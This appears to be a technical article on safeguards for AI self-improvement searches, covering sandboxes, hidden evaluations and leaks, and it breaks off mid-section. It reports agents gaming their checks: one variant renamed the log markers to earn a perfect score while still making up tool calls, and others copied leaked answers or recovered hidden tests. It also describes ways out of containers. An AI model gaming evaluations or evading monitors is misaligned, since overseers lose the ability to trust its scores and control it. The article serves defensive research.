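# Safeguards for running self-improvement searches: sandboxes, hidden evaluations, tamper-evident records and human approval of lineages

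## How a self-improvement search works and what its agents can change

A self-improvement search is an automated experiment in which AI agents modify their own code, a scoring program tests the results, and selected versions go on to modify themselves again. Each agent is a large language model wrapped in software called a harness. The model produces text, and the harness turns that text into action by supplying the tools, prompts, memory and control flow. Since the harness is code, an agent that can write code can change its own harness.

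The program under test in a self-improvement search writes its own successor and can rewrite some of the code that researchers rely on to observe it, a problem that ordinary software testing does not have.

Each round of self-modification produces a variant, which is one version of the agent. A variant and the ancestors its code descends from form a lineage. The archive stores the variants from which the search draws future parents. The controller is the program that runs the search. It picks parents, starts evaluations and updates the archive. The evaluator is the code and data that turn a variant's behaviour into a score.

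The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent can change about itself into assets (memory, skills, tools and context), architecture (the code that organises the work) and model parameters (the numerical weights inside the language model). According to the survey, deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse. The searches with published results described below all leave the weights unchanged, so a child agent inherits text that a person can read line by line. A search that retrained weights would pass on changes that nobody can read in that way, so applying the findings to such a system is extrapolation.

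### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. A variant changes its own code, and a benchmark then shows whether the change helped.

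The DGM search starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. In the main experiment, the agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), and its harness gave the model one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole.

A cycle begins when the controller picks a parent. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so the search favours strong agents that it has not yet explored much. Agents with a perfect score drop out, as they have nothing left to gain. For every other agent *i* in the archive, let α<sub>i</sub> be its score between 0 and 1, and n<sub>i</sub> the number of its children that can still edit a codebase. The appendix of the paper then gives the agent a weight w<sub>i</sub> and a selection probability p<sub>i</sub>:

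$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first factor is an S-shaped curve in the score, with midpoint α<sub>0</sub> = 0.5 and steepness λ = 10. The second factor halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a third of its original value after two. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After one working child, its weight drops to 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 of a childless agent at 40%. The starting agent, at 20%, begins with about 0.05. The weight never reaches zero, so any agent that is still eligible can become a parent again late in the search.

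A separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed each parent's evaluation logs, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text describes the parent as analysing its own. For the SWE-bench experiments, o1 received the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a benchmark problem, the patch the parent had produced, and the official tests with their results. It then chose one general improvement and described it as an issue that a programmer might file on a software project. The parent was given this issue and edited its own code to carry out the improvement, and the edited copy is the child.

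Showing o1 the official tests, which the agents never see during evaluation, could let answers leak into the code through the instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that they inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

The search then scores each child in stages, because full evaluations are expensive. On SWE-bench, every child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly check that it can still edit code. Those that pass attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive attempts a further 140. Many of the scores that guide the search are therefore based on 60 tasks, and with that many tasks chance alone can easily shift a middling score by six percentage points.

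Finally, the controller adds the child to the archive, whatever its score, as long as it compiles and can still edit a codebase. The search keeps weak variants because one may contain a feature that proves useful several generations later.

### The results of 2025

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from public Python projects; an agent solves one when its patch passes the project's tests. Over 80 iterations, the best DGM agent's score on 200 SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best hand-built open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked at the time scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate DGM run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results date from 2025, and newer models have long since replaced the ones used. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

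Most of the improvements look like things a competent engineer would have added. One variant let the editing tool view a range of lines, and a descendant let it replace a single string instead of a whole file. Another variant added a check that rejects a patch if it is empty or changes only test files, then makes the agent try again, for up to three attempts in all. In the winning lineage, the score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 before later descendants outscored every earlier agent in the archive.

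To find out what drove the gains, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. When the original agent made every modification, so that improved agents never did the editing, the search reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest working version, it reached 23.0%. A greedy version that always chose the top-scoring agent as parent reached 39.7%. Their reported repeat runs were on Polyglot, where three searches averaged 40.7% on the small task set with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the exact gaps on SWE-bench should be treated with some caution.

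The most useful evidence on whether the agents got better at programming, or only at the benchmark, comes from testing them on a different benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Tricks specific to SWE-bench would not easily explain that difference.

### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

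In the DGM, agents rewrite their tools and workflow, but the step that selects what to improve stays as the designers wrote it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), published at about the same time, describes a system called SICA in which the best agent so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and implements it. The best agent is the one with the highest utility score, which gives half its weight to the benchmark score, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed.

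SICA's score on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, rose from 17% to 53% in a run of 15 iterations that cost about $7,000. The score was 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14, so the peak is not very informative by itself. An overseer, which is a second language model, runs alongside the agent. It checks the agent's activity every 30 seconds by default and can message or cancel the agent if it seems stuck or off task. Robeyns and colleagues left the overseer open to self-modification, along with the tools and sub-agents, so a later variant could in principle weaken the mechanism that monitors it.

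Both systems rely on the overlap between the tasks their agents practise and the skill of self-modification. The tasks are coding tasks, and self-modification is also coding, so an agent that scores better tends to be better at modifying itself. This does not hold outside programming. For example, an agent that improves at judging research papers does not thereby improve at rewriting its own code.

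*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by separating the two jobs between a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which modifies the code. Both are part of one program, called a hyperagent, and the meta agent may rewrite any of it, including itself. *Hyperagents* drops the DGM's fixed instruction-writing step. Instead, the first meta agent gets a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, plus the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. The rest of the cycle follows the DGM closely. Parent selection uses nearly the same formula, except that the midpoint of the curve is the average score of the three best agents so far, so it changes during the search.

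Hyperagents raised the median test score over five runs from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review, where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, and from 0.060 to 0.372 on writing reward functions for a simulated walking robot. The unmodified DGM had a median of 0.0 on both. A DGM whose instruction step the researchers had rewritten by hand for each domain reached 0.590 and 0.348, but the difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant. This suggests that the editable procedure, with no human customisation, did about as well as the customised one.

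A transfer experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave each 50 iterations to produce a grader of Olympiad mathematics solutions. The median gain was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent, without its evolved task agent, gave 0.620, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure. However, the starting task agent scored zero because it could not put its answers in the required format. Any successor that fixed this would have scored much higher, which accounts for some of the gain.

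In some runs, the meta agents wrote a performance tracker that stores every generation's score in a file, and a persistent memory with notes on which generations did well and what to try next. Later generations read those notes before making changes. This matters for oversight because the search then has a second history, besides the researchers' log, that the agents both write and act on. Hyperagents also does not guarantee a plain-language statement of what each modification is for, which o1 writes in the DGM and a reviewer can compare with the code.

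### What agents can edit and what stays fixed

An appendix to the Hyperagents paper lists which components the agents can and cannot modify. The table compares them with the corresponding parts of the two earlier systems.

| Part of the system | SICA (2025) | DGM (2025) | Hyperagents (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Tools and control flow | Editable, including the overseer | Editable | Editable |
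| The agent's own logging and memory | Editable as part of the codebase | Editable | Editable |
| Improvement procedure | Editable: the agent finds and makes its own improvements | Partly: the agent that edits improves, but a fixed step writes its instructions | Editable |
| Parent selection | Outer loop takes the best agent by a set formula | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Evaluator and task data | Standard benchmarks, plus two defined inside the agent's codebase | Fixed benchmark suite | Fixed |
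| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The evaluator row simplifies how agents and evaluators are separated. Robeyns and colleagues defined two of SICA's benchmarks, on file editing and code navigation, in the same codebase that the agents edit. In the DGM, the controller runs a fixed set of tasks, but the paper's ethics statement describes the scope of self-improvement as the agent's Python code "and evaluation harnesses". One published code change also shows the agent's main file importing functions with names such as `get_report_score` from its own utilities folder. This doesn't mean that a variant could alter the score the controller recorded, but the separation between an agent and its evaluator does depend on particular files and permissions, which somebody has to check.

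The two systems also keep parts fixed for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluator, task data, model, iteration budget and parent selection in Hyperagents out of the agents' reach for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. In the DGM, parent selection stayed fixed because letting it evolve would have required too much computing power. Both papers name wider self-modification as future work, and Hyperagents already includes a preliminary trial of editable parent selection. A safeguard that assumes a fixed outer loop therefore relies on a design choice that the designers hope to relax.

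### Three ways a search can go wrong

Objective hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues use the term in the DGM paper and compare it to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Objective hacking is one of three failures that are easy to confuse because each can leave the same trace in the code.

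The simplest failure is a model accidentally breaking its harness while editing it. This happens often. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the variants could still perform basic code editing. The controller catches this kind of damage because a variant that cannot edit files fails its first ten tasks and never enters the archive. It does not catch damage that leaves the score unchanged. If an edit drops half the entries from a variant's log, the variant still solves its tasks and enters the archive, and its children inherit the defective logging.

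Selection can also favour inflated scores without any agent intending it. Suppose a careless change makes the evaluator count failures as successes, raising a variant's score from 30% to 60%. Under the DGM's formula, the first factor of the variant's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73. With the same number of children, it becomes about six times as likely to reproduce relative to its rivals, and its children copy the flaw. The formula uses only the score and the number of children, so it doesn't account for how the score was obtained. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues observed a variant that earned a perfect score for avoiding made-up tool calls by removing the markers that the evaluator searched for. SICA offers a borderline case. Its agents built a code-navigation tool, and Robeyns and colleagues remark that it perhaps exploited the fact that the benchmarks were mostly in Python. The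 tool worked, but the score may have overstated how widely it would work elsewhere.

Deliberate subversion, in which an agent works against its overseers, is a different kind of problem. Such an agent might behave well only when it recognises a test, or hide a harmful change inside a useful one. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents. That is reassuring about this search, which used models from 2024 and early 2025 and aimed only to raise coding scores. It is weak evidence about stronger agents, partly because it rests on the researchers' own monitoring of performance and code changes, which a capable and deceptive agent would try to evade. Zhang and colleagues also credit the safety of the experiments partly to the models' limitations.

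The evidence from these searches thus covers accidental breakage and selection for inflated scores, but deliberate subversion remains untested. A reviewer will often be unable to tell which of the three caused a given change. A log marker could have been deleted in clumsy tidying, by a chance mutation that selection then rewarded, or as part of a plan, and the code may look identical in all three cases.

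### The controls

The safeguards proposed for these searches act at different points in the cycle. Sandboxing runs the variants and their evaluations in isolated environments that limit what a faulty or hostile program can reach. A hidden evaluation keeps its code, test items or answers where the variants cannot read them. A tamper-evident log records the changes and scores of each lineage so that later alterations can be detected, though not prevented. An audit of inherited code looks for harness tampering, meaning changes made by the agents that corrupt how the search runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its variants. The selection objective can include safety measurements, so that variants are not chosen as parents on skill alone. A reproduction gate is a rule or a person that determines whether a variant may become a parent. Access restrictions keep the code and permissions behind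 all these controls outside what the agents can edit.

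## Sandboxing the agents and their evaluations

The controller runs every new variant before anyone has read its code. A sandbox protects the machine and the outside world from that code, but it does not show whether the variant's score is legitimate or whether its code is fit to pass on to later variants.

A variant can do harm without malicious intent. In the README for the DGM code, Zhang and colleagues warn that the program runs untrusted code written by a model. They consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely with their models and settings, but say the code may still behave destructively because the model isn't capable or aligned enough. An agent may also follow instructions embedded in the text it reads, such as a project's README, according to Anthropic's deployment guide for its coding agent Claude Code. Agents in a search read a lot of unscreened text, from public software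 projects to the logs of earlier variants.

### What each layer restricts

The host is the machine that runs the sandbox. File-system isolation gives the variant its own set of files, so a variant that deletes everything it can find destroys only a disposable copy. Operators often make an exception by mounting a folder, which makes part of the host's disk visible inside the sandbox. A read-write mount lets the variant change the host's files in that folder. A read-only mount prevents changes, but the variant can still read everything in the folder, including any test answers or passwords.

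Process isolation keeps a variant from inspecting or stopping programs outside its sandbox, such as the controller or another variant's evaluation. Network restrictions limit which other computers it can contact. Even when the host's files are safe, a variant with an open connection could download software, send data out or reach other machines in the laboratory.

Credentials need separate treatment because an access key often works from anywhere. Destroying the sandbox does not cancel a key that the variant has already copied into a log or its own source code. To address this risk, Zhang and colleagues promised to remove API keys, the passwords programs use to call online services, from the DGM logs before releasing the logs.

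Limits on time, memory and processor use deal with variants that hang or use up resources that other work needs. Third-party documentation of the released Hyperagents code, hosted on Mintlify, lists time limits of six hours for self-modification, five for an evaluation and one for choosing the next parent. Such limits end infinite loops, but they don't stop a destructive command that takes only seconds. A variant can also make many expensive model calls in six hours, so a search billed per call needs a spending limit too.

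### Containers and virtual machines

The published searches run their variants in containers, usually with Docker. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system gives a private view of files, other processes and the network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out every request to open a file, start a process or send data. Programs in a container use the same kernel as the controller, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container and take control of the host.

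A virtual machine simulates a whole computer and runs a separate kernel on it. A program that takes over this inner kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that provides the simulated hardware. A hypervisor usually accepts far fewer kinds of request than a kernel does, so an attacker has fewer ways to attack it. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, but this matters little when a single variant may run for hours.

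A virtual machine's separate kernel closes only one way out. If the operator gives the machine an open internet connection, a writable shared folder or a valid key, a variant can use them just as it could from a container. Hardware access also weakens the boundary, because the variant can then call the device's driver. The documented Hyperagents code gives containers access to the host's graphics processors only for the robotics tasks, which need them.

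The safety page on Mintlify describes the Docker sandbox as "not a complete security boundary" and recommends running the whole search on a dedicated computer or virtual machine that holds no sensitive data. This confines an escape to the experiment, but a variant that got out of its container would be on the same machine as the controller, the archive and the evaluator, which decide whether it reproduces. Protecting them requires running them on a separate machine.

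The controller also has more power than its small role suggests. The DGM's README recommends adding the user to the Docker group if setup produces a permission error. On a standard installation, members of that group effectively have administrator rights over the host, so a variant that took over the controller would gain those rights.

### The one connection every variant needs

Each variant needs a language model, which often runs on another company's servers. With an ordinary coding agent, a developer can keep the trusted harness outside the sandbox, where it calls the model and sends only the model's shell commands into the sandbox. The sandbox then needs no network access. In a self-improvement search, the agents have rewritten the harness, so it has to run inside the sandbox, and the sandbox has to let its calls to the model through.

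The simplest solution is to give the sandbox open network access and a key, but the variant can then contact any address and could copy the key.

A safer option is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives each request, decides whether to forward it and returns the reply. The sandbox's only exit leads to the proxy. Docker's product for sandboxing agents uses this approach to intercept calls to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and add the credentials. Docker states that the login token for its AI gateway never enters the sandbox. The agent sees a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real token only to requests for docker.com addresses. If a variant copied the placeholder into its code, its descendants would not inherit a usable token.

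The proxy can also limit spending, keep a copy of every prompt and reply, and fix which model answers, so a variant cannot switch to a stronger one. It still has to let text through in both directions. Some providers offer models that can search the web or run code on the provider's servers, and a variant that requested such a feature would gain indirect internet access through an approved address. The proxy therefore has to check which features each request would use, as well as its destination.

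Researchers can avoid sending model calls to an outside provider by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own hardware.

### What the published searches report

According to the ethics statement of Zhang and colleagues, the DGM's agents ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time and resource limits, limited network access and no ability to modify the host. The statement does not specify how network access was limited. The agents used models through the providers' online interfaces, so there must have been some route out of the sandboxes. The README's setup instructions place the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the host's shell settings but do not explain how the keys or the calls cross the sandbox boundary.

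In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues describe Docker containers with a restricted workspace and "no general external network access", wording that leaves room for calls to the model. The documentation on Mintlify describes a much looser setup, in which each container uses host networking so that the agent can reach the model providers. The container therefore shares the host's network connection, and a variant can contact everything the host can, including services that accept connections only from the host itself. The container also mounts the host's code repository with write permission.

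The two accounts can both be true. Containers that use host networking have the same network access as the host, so if the experiments ran behind a company firewall, the containers would have had no general internet access. The documentation's build instructions mention environments that rely on a forwarded proxy, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The experiments may also have used different settings from the released code. Either way, a researcher who followed the documentation on an ordinary computer would not get the isolation the paper describes.

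The keys raise a similar problem. The installation page on Mintlify has users put their provider keys in a file in the repository's root folder. The safety page advises against keeping secrets anywhere in the repository, but makes an exception for this file and recommends listing it in `.gitignore`. That keeps the file out of version control but does not hide it from a container that mounts the folder. The harness calls the model from inside the container, so it would need a working key anyway unless a proxy supplied one.

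*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest settings. Its search, the MGM, builds on the DGM's design but lets an agent learn from several recorded attempts at once, including attempts by agents from other lineages. The MGM runs self-modification and evaluation in isolated containers with no network access and read-only mounts of the host's files. Liu and colleagues present this as the protocol of earlier searches, although the DGM allowed limited network access.

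Taken literally, "no network access" would cut the agents off from their model, and the ethics statement does not explain how the calls got through. The main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that fits easily on the eight H100 graphics processors listed in the paper. The agents could therefore have reached a model running next to the containers over a local channel, and "no network" would then mean no external network.

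The table compares the settings in the three safety statements with those in the Hyperagents documentation.

| Setting | DGM | Hyperagents, paper | Hyperagents, documented code | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Isolated sandboxes | Docker containers | New Docker container for each generation | Isolated containers |
| Host's files | Agents cannot modify the host | Restricted workspace | Repository mounted read-write | Mounted read-only |
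| Network | Limited | No general external access | Same access as the host | None |
| Route to the model | Providers' interfaces, details not stated | Not stated | Direct from the container | Not stated |
| Time and compute | Strict limits on both | Limits on time, memory and compute | Time limits; the operator sets the rest | Not stated |

The safety statements list settings but report no attempts to break them. They show what the researchers intended to block, which is weaker evidence than a test of the barriers would be. Before the first variant runs, anyone repeating such a search should try to reach a forbidden address and write to a forbidden folder from inside the sandbox.

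### What passes from one sandbox to the next

Destroying a sandbox normally disposes of whatever went wrong inside it, but in a self-improvement search the most important product, the agent's change to the code, is kept. In the Hyperagents loop, as described on Mintlify, the controller starts a fresh container and reconstructs the chosen parent exactly by applying every code change from the parent's lineage. The meta agent then edits this code, producing one more change. The controller copies the change and the evaluation results to the host and deletes the container.

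Suppose a variant adds a line of code that sends its logs to an outside address. The sandbox blocks the connection, the line fails silently and the variant's score stays the same, but the line enters the archive with the rest of the code. Every descendant that keeps the line will run it with whatever permissions its own sandbox grants. If researchers later give one of these descendants internet access to try it on real projects, the line will send that agent's logs to the outside address.

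Liu and colleagues recognise that an erroneous or adversarial self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants, and they call for a fresh review of the execution boundary before anyone uses such agents outside the sandbox. That review has to cover the inherited code as well as the new permissions. According to Mintlify, the Hyperagents code records the patches each generation inherited, which at least makes it possible to search for the edit that caused a problem.

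Agents can pass information, as well as code, through the archive. A Hyperagents meta agent can consult earlier agents and their evaluation results. An MGM agent may receive the record of an attempt by an agent from another lineage. Even when two variants run in containers with no network connection, the first can therefore send information to the second by writing it into its record, if the second later reads that record.

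Closing this channel would reduce performance. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the full MGM reached 93.2%, but only 74.6% when Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages. They ran few repeats, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a designer would have good reason to keep the comparisons. Restricting what crosses the boundary is more realistic. The controller can accept only size-limited text patches to permitted files, and can show later agents a record of each variant written by the evaluator instead of by the variant itself.

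A writable mount lets one generation pass files to the next without going through the archive. The documented Hyperagents loop tries to prevent this by restoring the repository to its original state after each generation. However, its Git commands don't remove untracked files that Git is set to ignore, so these could appear in the next container. The clean-up also runs inside the container, where a variant may have altered the tools that perform it. Giving each container its own copy of the repository and deleting that copy from outside the container would be more reliable.

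### Separate sandboxes for self-modification and scoring

In the documented Hyperagents loop, self-modification and scoring happen in the same container. The meta agent edits the code, the controller checks that the new program loads, and the evaluation program then runs and writes a report from which the controller reads the score. Anything the meta agent left behind is still there when scoring begins. This could be a background process, a modified system library or a change to the scoring code, which is in the same writable folder.

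Sharing a container can spoil the experiment even if no agent tries to cheat. The controller attributes the score to the patch, which is all that the children inherit. If the score partly depended on a library that the meta agent had installed in the container, the search would favour a parent for an advantage its children lack. A reviewer would not see the library in the patch.

The remedy is to pass only the patch from one stage to the next. The controller starts a sandbox that holds the parent's code and the past results the agent may consult. When the agent finishes, the controller extracts the patch and destroys the sandbox. It then builds a second sandbox from a clean image, applies the patch and gives the variant its tasks. A grader outside the sandbox scores the variant's answers, so the variant can neither read nor change the scoring code.

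For programming tasks, the grader should use a third sandbox, because it has to execute the variant's answer. On SWE-bench, the grader runs the project's tests on code that the variant has edited. The sandbox should contain the tests but not the agent, and a program outside it should record the result.

Separation also allows narrower permissions. An agent needs old logs but not test items while it modifies itself, and the tasks but not the archive while it is being scored. The sandbox that runs the tests doesn't need a language model, so it can usually run without a network connection. The extra containers typically take only seconds to start, while the stages may last for hours.

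Similar care is needed whenever agents can edit another part of the search. When researchers let the Hyperagents meta agent change the rule for selecting parents, the controller runs that rule in a container instead of on the host, according to Mintlify. This protects the host from the code, but the controller still acts on the rule's output, so a corrupted rule could misdirect the search from inside the sandbox.

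### How much depends on the models' limits

Zhang and colleagues attributed the safety of the DGM experiments to both sandboxing and the models' limitations. These are connected, because a container with a few weak points may be good enough for a program that would find them only by accident, but not for one that searches for them. In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues expect that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable.

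When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best DGM agent, its score on 200 SWE-bench tasks rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. Such an upgrade may also make the agent better at finding a weak point in its container, so a laboratory should test the sandbox again after changing the model.

A model's good behaviour in ordinary use also offers only limited reassurance. According to the safety page on Mintlify, the Hyperagents experiments used well-aligned models that were unlikely to produce overtly malicious output. However, the search pushes their behaviour in new directions over many generations, and the page warns that alignment guarantees are weakest under those conditions.

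Testing one sandbox at a time cannot reveal whether agents can communicate through a shared service. The DGM ran only two to four iterations in parallel, but in a larger search, many sandboxes would need to be tested together. Monitoring outgoing traffic from outside the sandboxes, with an automatic stop when an unexpected connection appears, could catch some of what those tests miss.

Such monitoring is difficult if the network is open. Every variant in a search has to send requests to a language model, so a filter for suspicious traffic could easily mistake a forbidden call for a normal one. A sandbox avoids this problem if its only network connection is to a proxy for the approved model.

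## Hiding the evaluation from the agents it selects

A variant can stay inside its sandbox and still get an inflated score. If it can read the scoring code or find the answers, it can pass the tests without doing the work, and the controller will then favour it as a parent. Researchers hide the evaluation to prevent this, but two problems remain even when they succeed. A variant may control the evidence that the hidden scorer reads, and a search that reuses the same test many times will select lucky variants as well as good ones.

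### What researchers can withhold

Researchers can withhold four parts of an evaluation: the scoring code, the test items, the answers and the detailed feedback.

A variant that has read the scoring code can tailor its output to the checks. If the scorer searches a log for certain words, the variant can leave those words out. Hiding the code makes this harder, but an honest variant may then fail over a convention it could not look up. Format alone can decide a score, as it did for the starting agent in the Hyperagents experiment on grading mathematics. Researchers can avoid most of these failures by publishing the format and hiding the rest of the code.

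Test items are harder to hide, because a variant has to read a task to attempt it. Researchers can still withhold the items while an agent edits its own code, and they can reserve some items that the search never uses. Both measures make it harder for an agent to tailor its code to particular tasks. However, each reserved item leaves the search with fewer items for telling good variants from bad ones.

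Hiding the answers does the least harm, since an honest agent does not need them. The public Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see the results of the official tests once and then try again. In the DGM's Polyglot runs, Zhang and colleagues withheld those results and reported first-attempt scores. The main drawback is that readers cannot compare these scores directly with the leaderboard's.

Detailed feedback, which identifies the items a variant failed and what went wrong, is the most useful part of an evaluation for improving an agent, but it also reveals the most about the test. Pass-or-fail results on 50 tasks have 2<sup>50</sup> possible combinations, while a total score has 51 possible values and an accept-or-reject verdict has two. In the DGM, o1 received the log of a failed task with a fixed prompt to propose general improvements, which discourages fixes that help with only one task.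 Hyperagents makes the improvement procedure editable, so such an instruction might not survive into later generations.

A small experiment suggests that an agent can sometimes manage with very little feedback. In Park and Choi (2026), *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent edited a sign-up website for six rounds. A simulator that the agent could not reach counted how many users would sign up, and the controlling program kept a change only if the count rose. The sites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. Agents that learned the count after each round reached 113.0, while those that learned only whether their change was kept reached 110.0. With three runs per condition and widely overlapping results, the pilot could not have detected a modest loss in sign-ups from withholding the count. The website also had obvious faults that every agent began to fix in the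 first round. Withholding error messages would probably do more harm to an agent debugging its own harness.

### A hidden checker that read an editable log

In a side experiment with the DGM, a variant defeated a checker whose code it could not see. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool calls when its input became very long, writing out the call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the tool. In one log, it reported that six database tests had passed, but it had run none of them. The researchers used the DGM to search for a harness that would fix this.

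Each variant attempted only three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered this enough because an agent that makes up tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. A task earned points only if its log contained no made-up calls. It then earned up to one point for that and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The variant's score was the average over the three tasks, so it ranged from 0 to 2.

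To detect made-up tool calls, the harness wrote special markers into its log whenever a tool ran. The checker searched the model's ordinary text for the same markers. If they appeared there, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two notable variants. Node 96 scored 1.67, which is five of the six available points. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use, then tried various remedies for false claims of tool use, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when the harness detected that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues did not count this as objective hacking. Deleting the text removes what the checker detects, but it also keeps later steps from relying on a false result.

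Node 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. In the second, the agent replaced the marker lines with a structured record of the same tool calls, and a code comment described this as a change of format. The checker no longer found any markers, but the model still made up tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when the checking functions were visible. Neither the main text nor the appendix on this experiment gives a rate, so the size of the benefit from hiding them is unknown. Hiding the functions wasn't enough on its own, because the checker read a signal produced by code that the agents could edit. The agents could also tell from the instruction to leave the markers alone that the markers mattered.

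A better checker would get its evidence from outside the variant, for example from the proxy's copies of the model's replies. In the large providers' standard interfaces, a reply lists real tool calls separately from ordinary text, so a checker could compare the two without using the harness's log. Node 114's edit would not have affected this comparison.

The checker should also treat missing evidence as a failure. An agent can hardly solve a SWE-bench task without using a tool, so a log with no markers should have earned zero points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a system where one model rated software. Another model rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The rater's output became unreadable, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3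 out of 5 for every quality. Since 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

A scorer may measure the wrong thing even if agents can neither read nor influence it. In Park and Choi's experiment, one agent removed the email verification step from the website. Simulated sign-ups rose, so the scorer rewarded the change, but the owner of a real site might not want more unverified accounts.

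### Answers left within reach

Some evaluations that were supposed to be hidden have exposed their answers by accident. Wahi ran automated loops that improved the instructions of agents reviewing commercial contracts. In early runs, the agents could open files, and they copied the expected answers from previous evaluation results left in the workspace. On a set of 47 contract cases, they passed 100%, compared with 68.1% in a cleaned sandbox without tools. Across six sets of cases, the exposed runs all reached 100%, while the clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Some of the difference may come from the agents losing their tools in the clean runs. The account is one practitioner's field report, and nobody has independently checked it.

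A self-improvement search is especially prone to this kind of leak because it saves evaluation logs for later generations to study. If a log records the expected answer next to the variant's own, later variants can look up the expected answer in the archive.

Wahi discovered the copying through a badly written test case. Its expected answer identified the full stop in a standard preamble as a serious contract violation, which no honest reviewer would do. An agent that passed all 47 cases must therefore have seen the answers. Wahi now deliberately adds such impossible cases, calls them canaries, and audits the system whenever an agent gets a perfect score. Canaries are easy to add and can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated. However, an agent that copied most of the answers and made one honest mistake would not trigger an audit. Auditing the system whenever an agent passes a canary would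 be safer, although a capable agent might still recognise the canary and avoid copying its answer.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) report that the published Hyperagents code gave agents access to the hidden tests and reference solutions for Polyglot-style tasks. The code kept both out of the agent's working files but left them in the project's version history, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered them in some preliminary runs. The Hyperagents researchers confirmed the leak and the proposed fix, which removes the history from the agent's container. Roesner and Kohno found the same flaw in the original DGM code.

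The discovery does not show that the published Polyglot scores were inflated. Roesner and Kohno note that the older models used in those experiments, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may never have exploited the leak. A newer model can exploit a leak that its predecessor did not, so a laboratory that upgrades the model in its search should check for leaks again as well as retest the sandbox.

Park and Choi show how to check that an agent cannot reach its scorer. They stored a secret string on the simulator's private network. Before each run, a trusted program fetched the string to prove that the server was working. The agent's container then tried to fetch it and to read the simulator's records, and the run could start only if both attempts failed. Throughout the run, another check scanned everything the agent produced and would have stopped the experiment if it found the string. The string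 never appeared in the agent's output.

A self-improvement search could do something similar by placing a distinctive string in every answer file and scanning patches and logs for it. This would catch an agent that copied a whole file, but not one that read an answer and reworded it.

### What held-out tests reveal

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a score on visible tests overstates a program's quality. The benchmark contains 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The coding agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The researchers then run a second, held-out set that the agent never sees.

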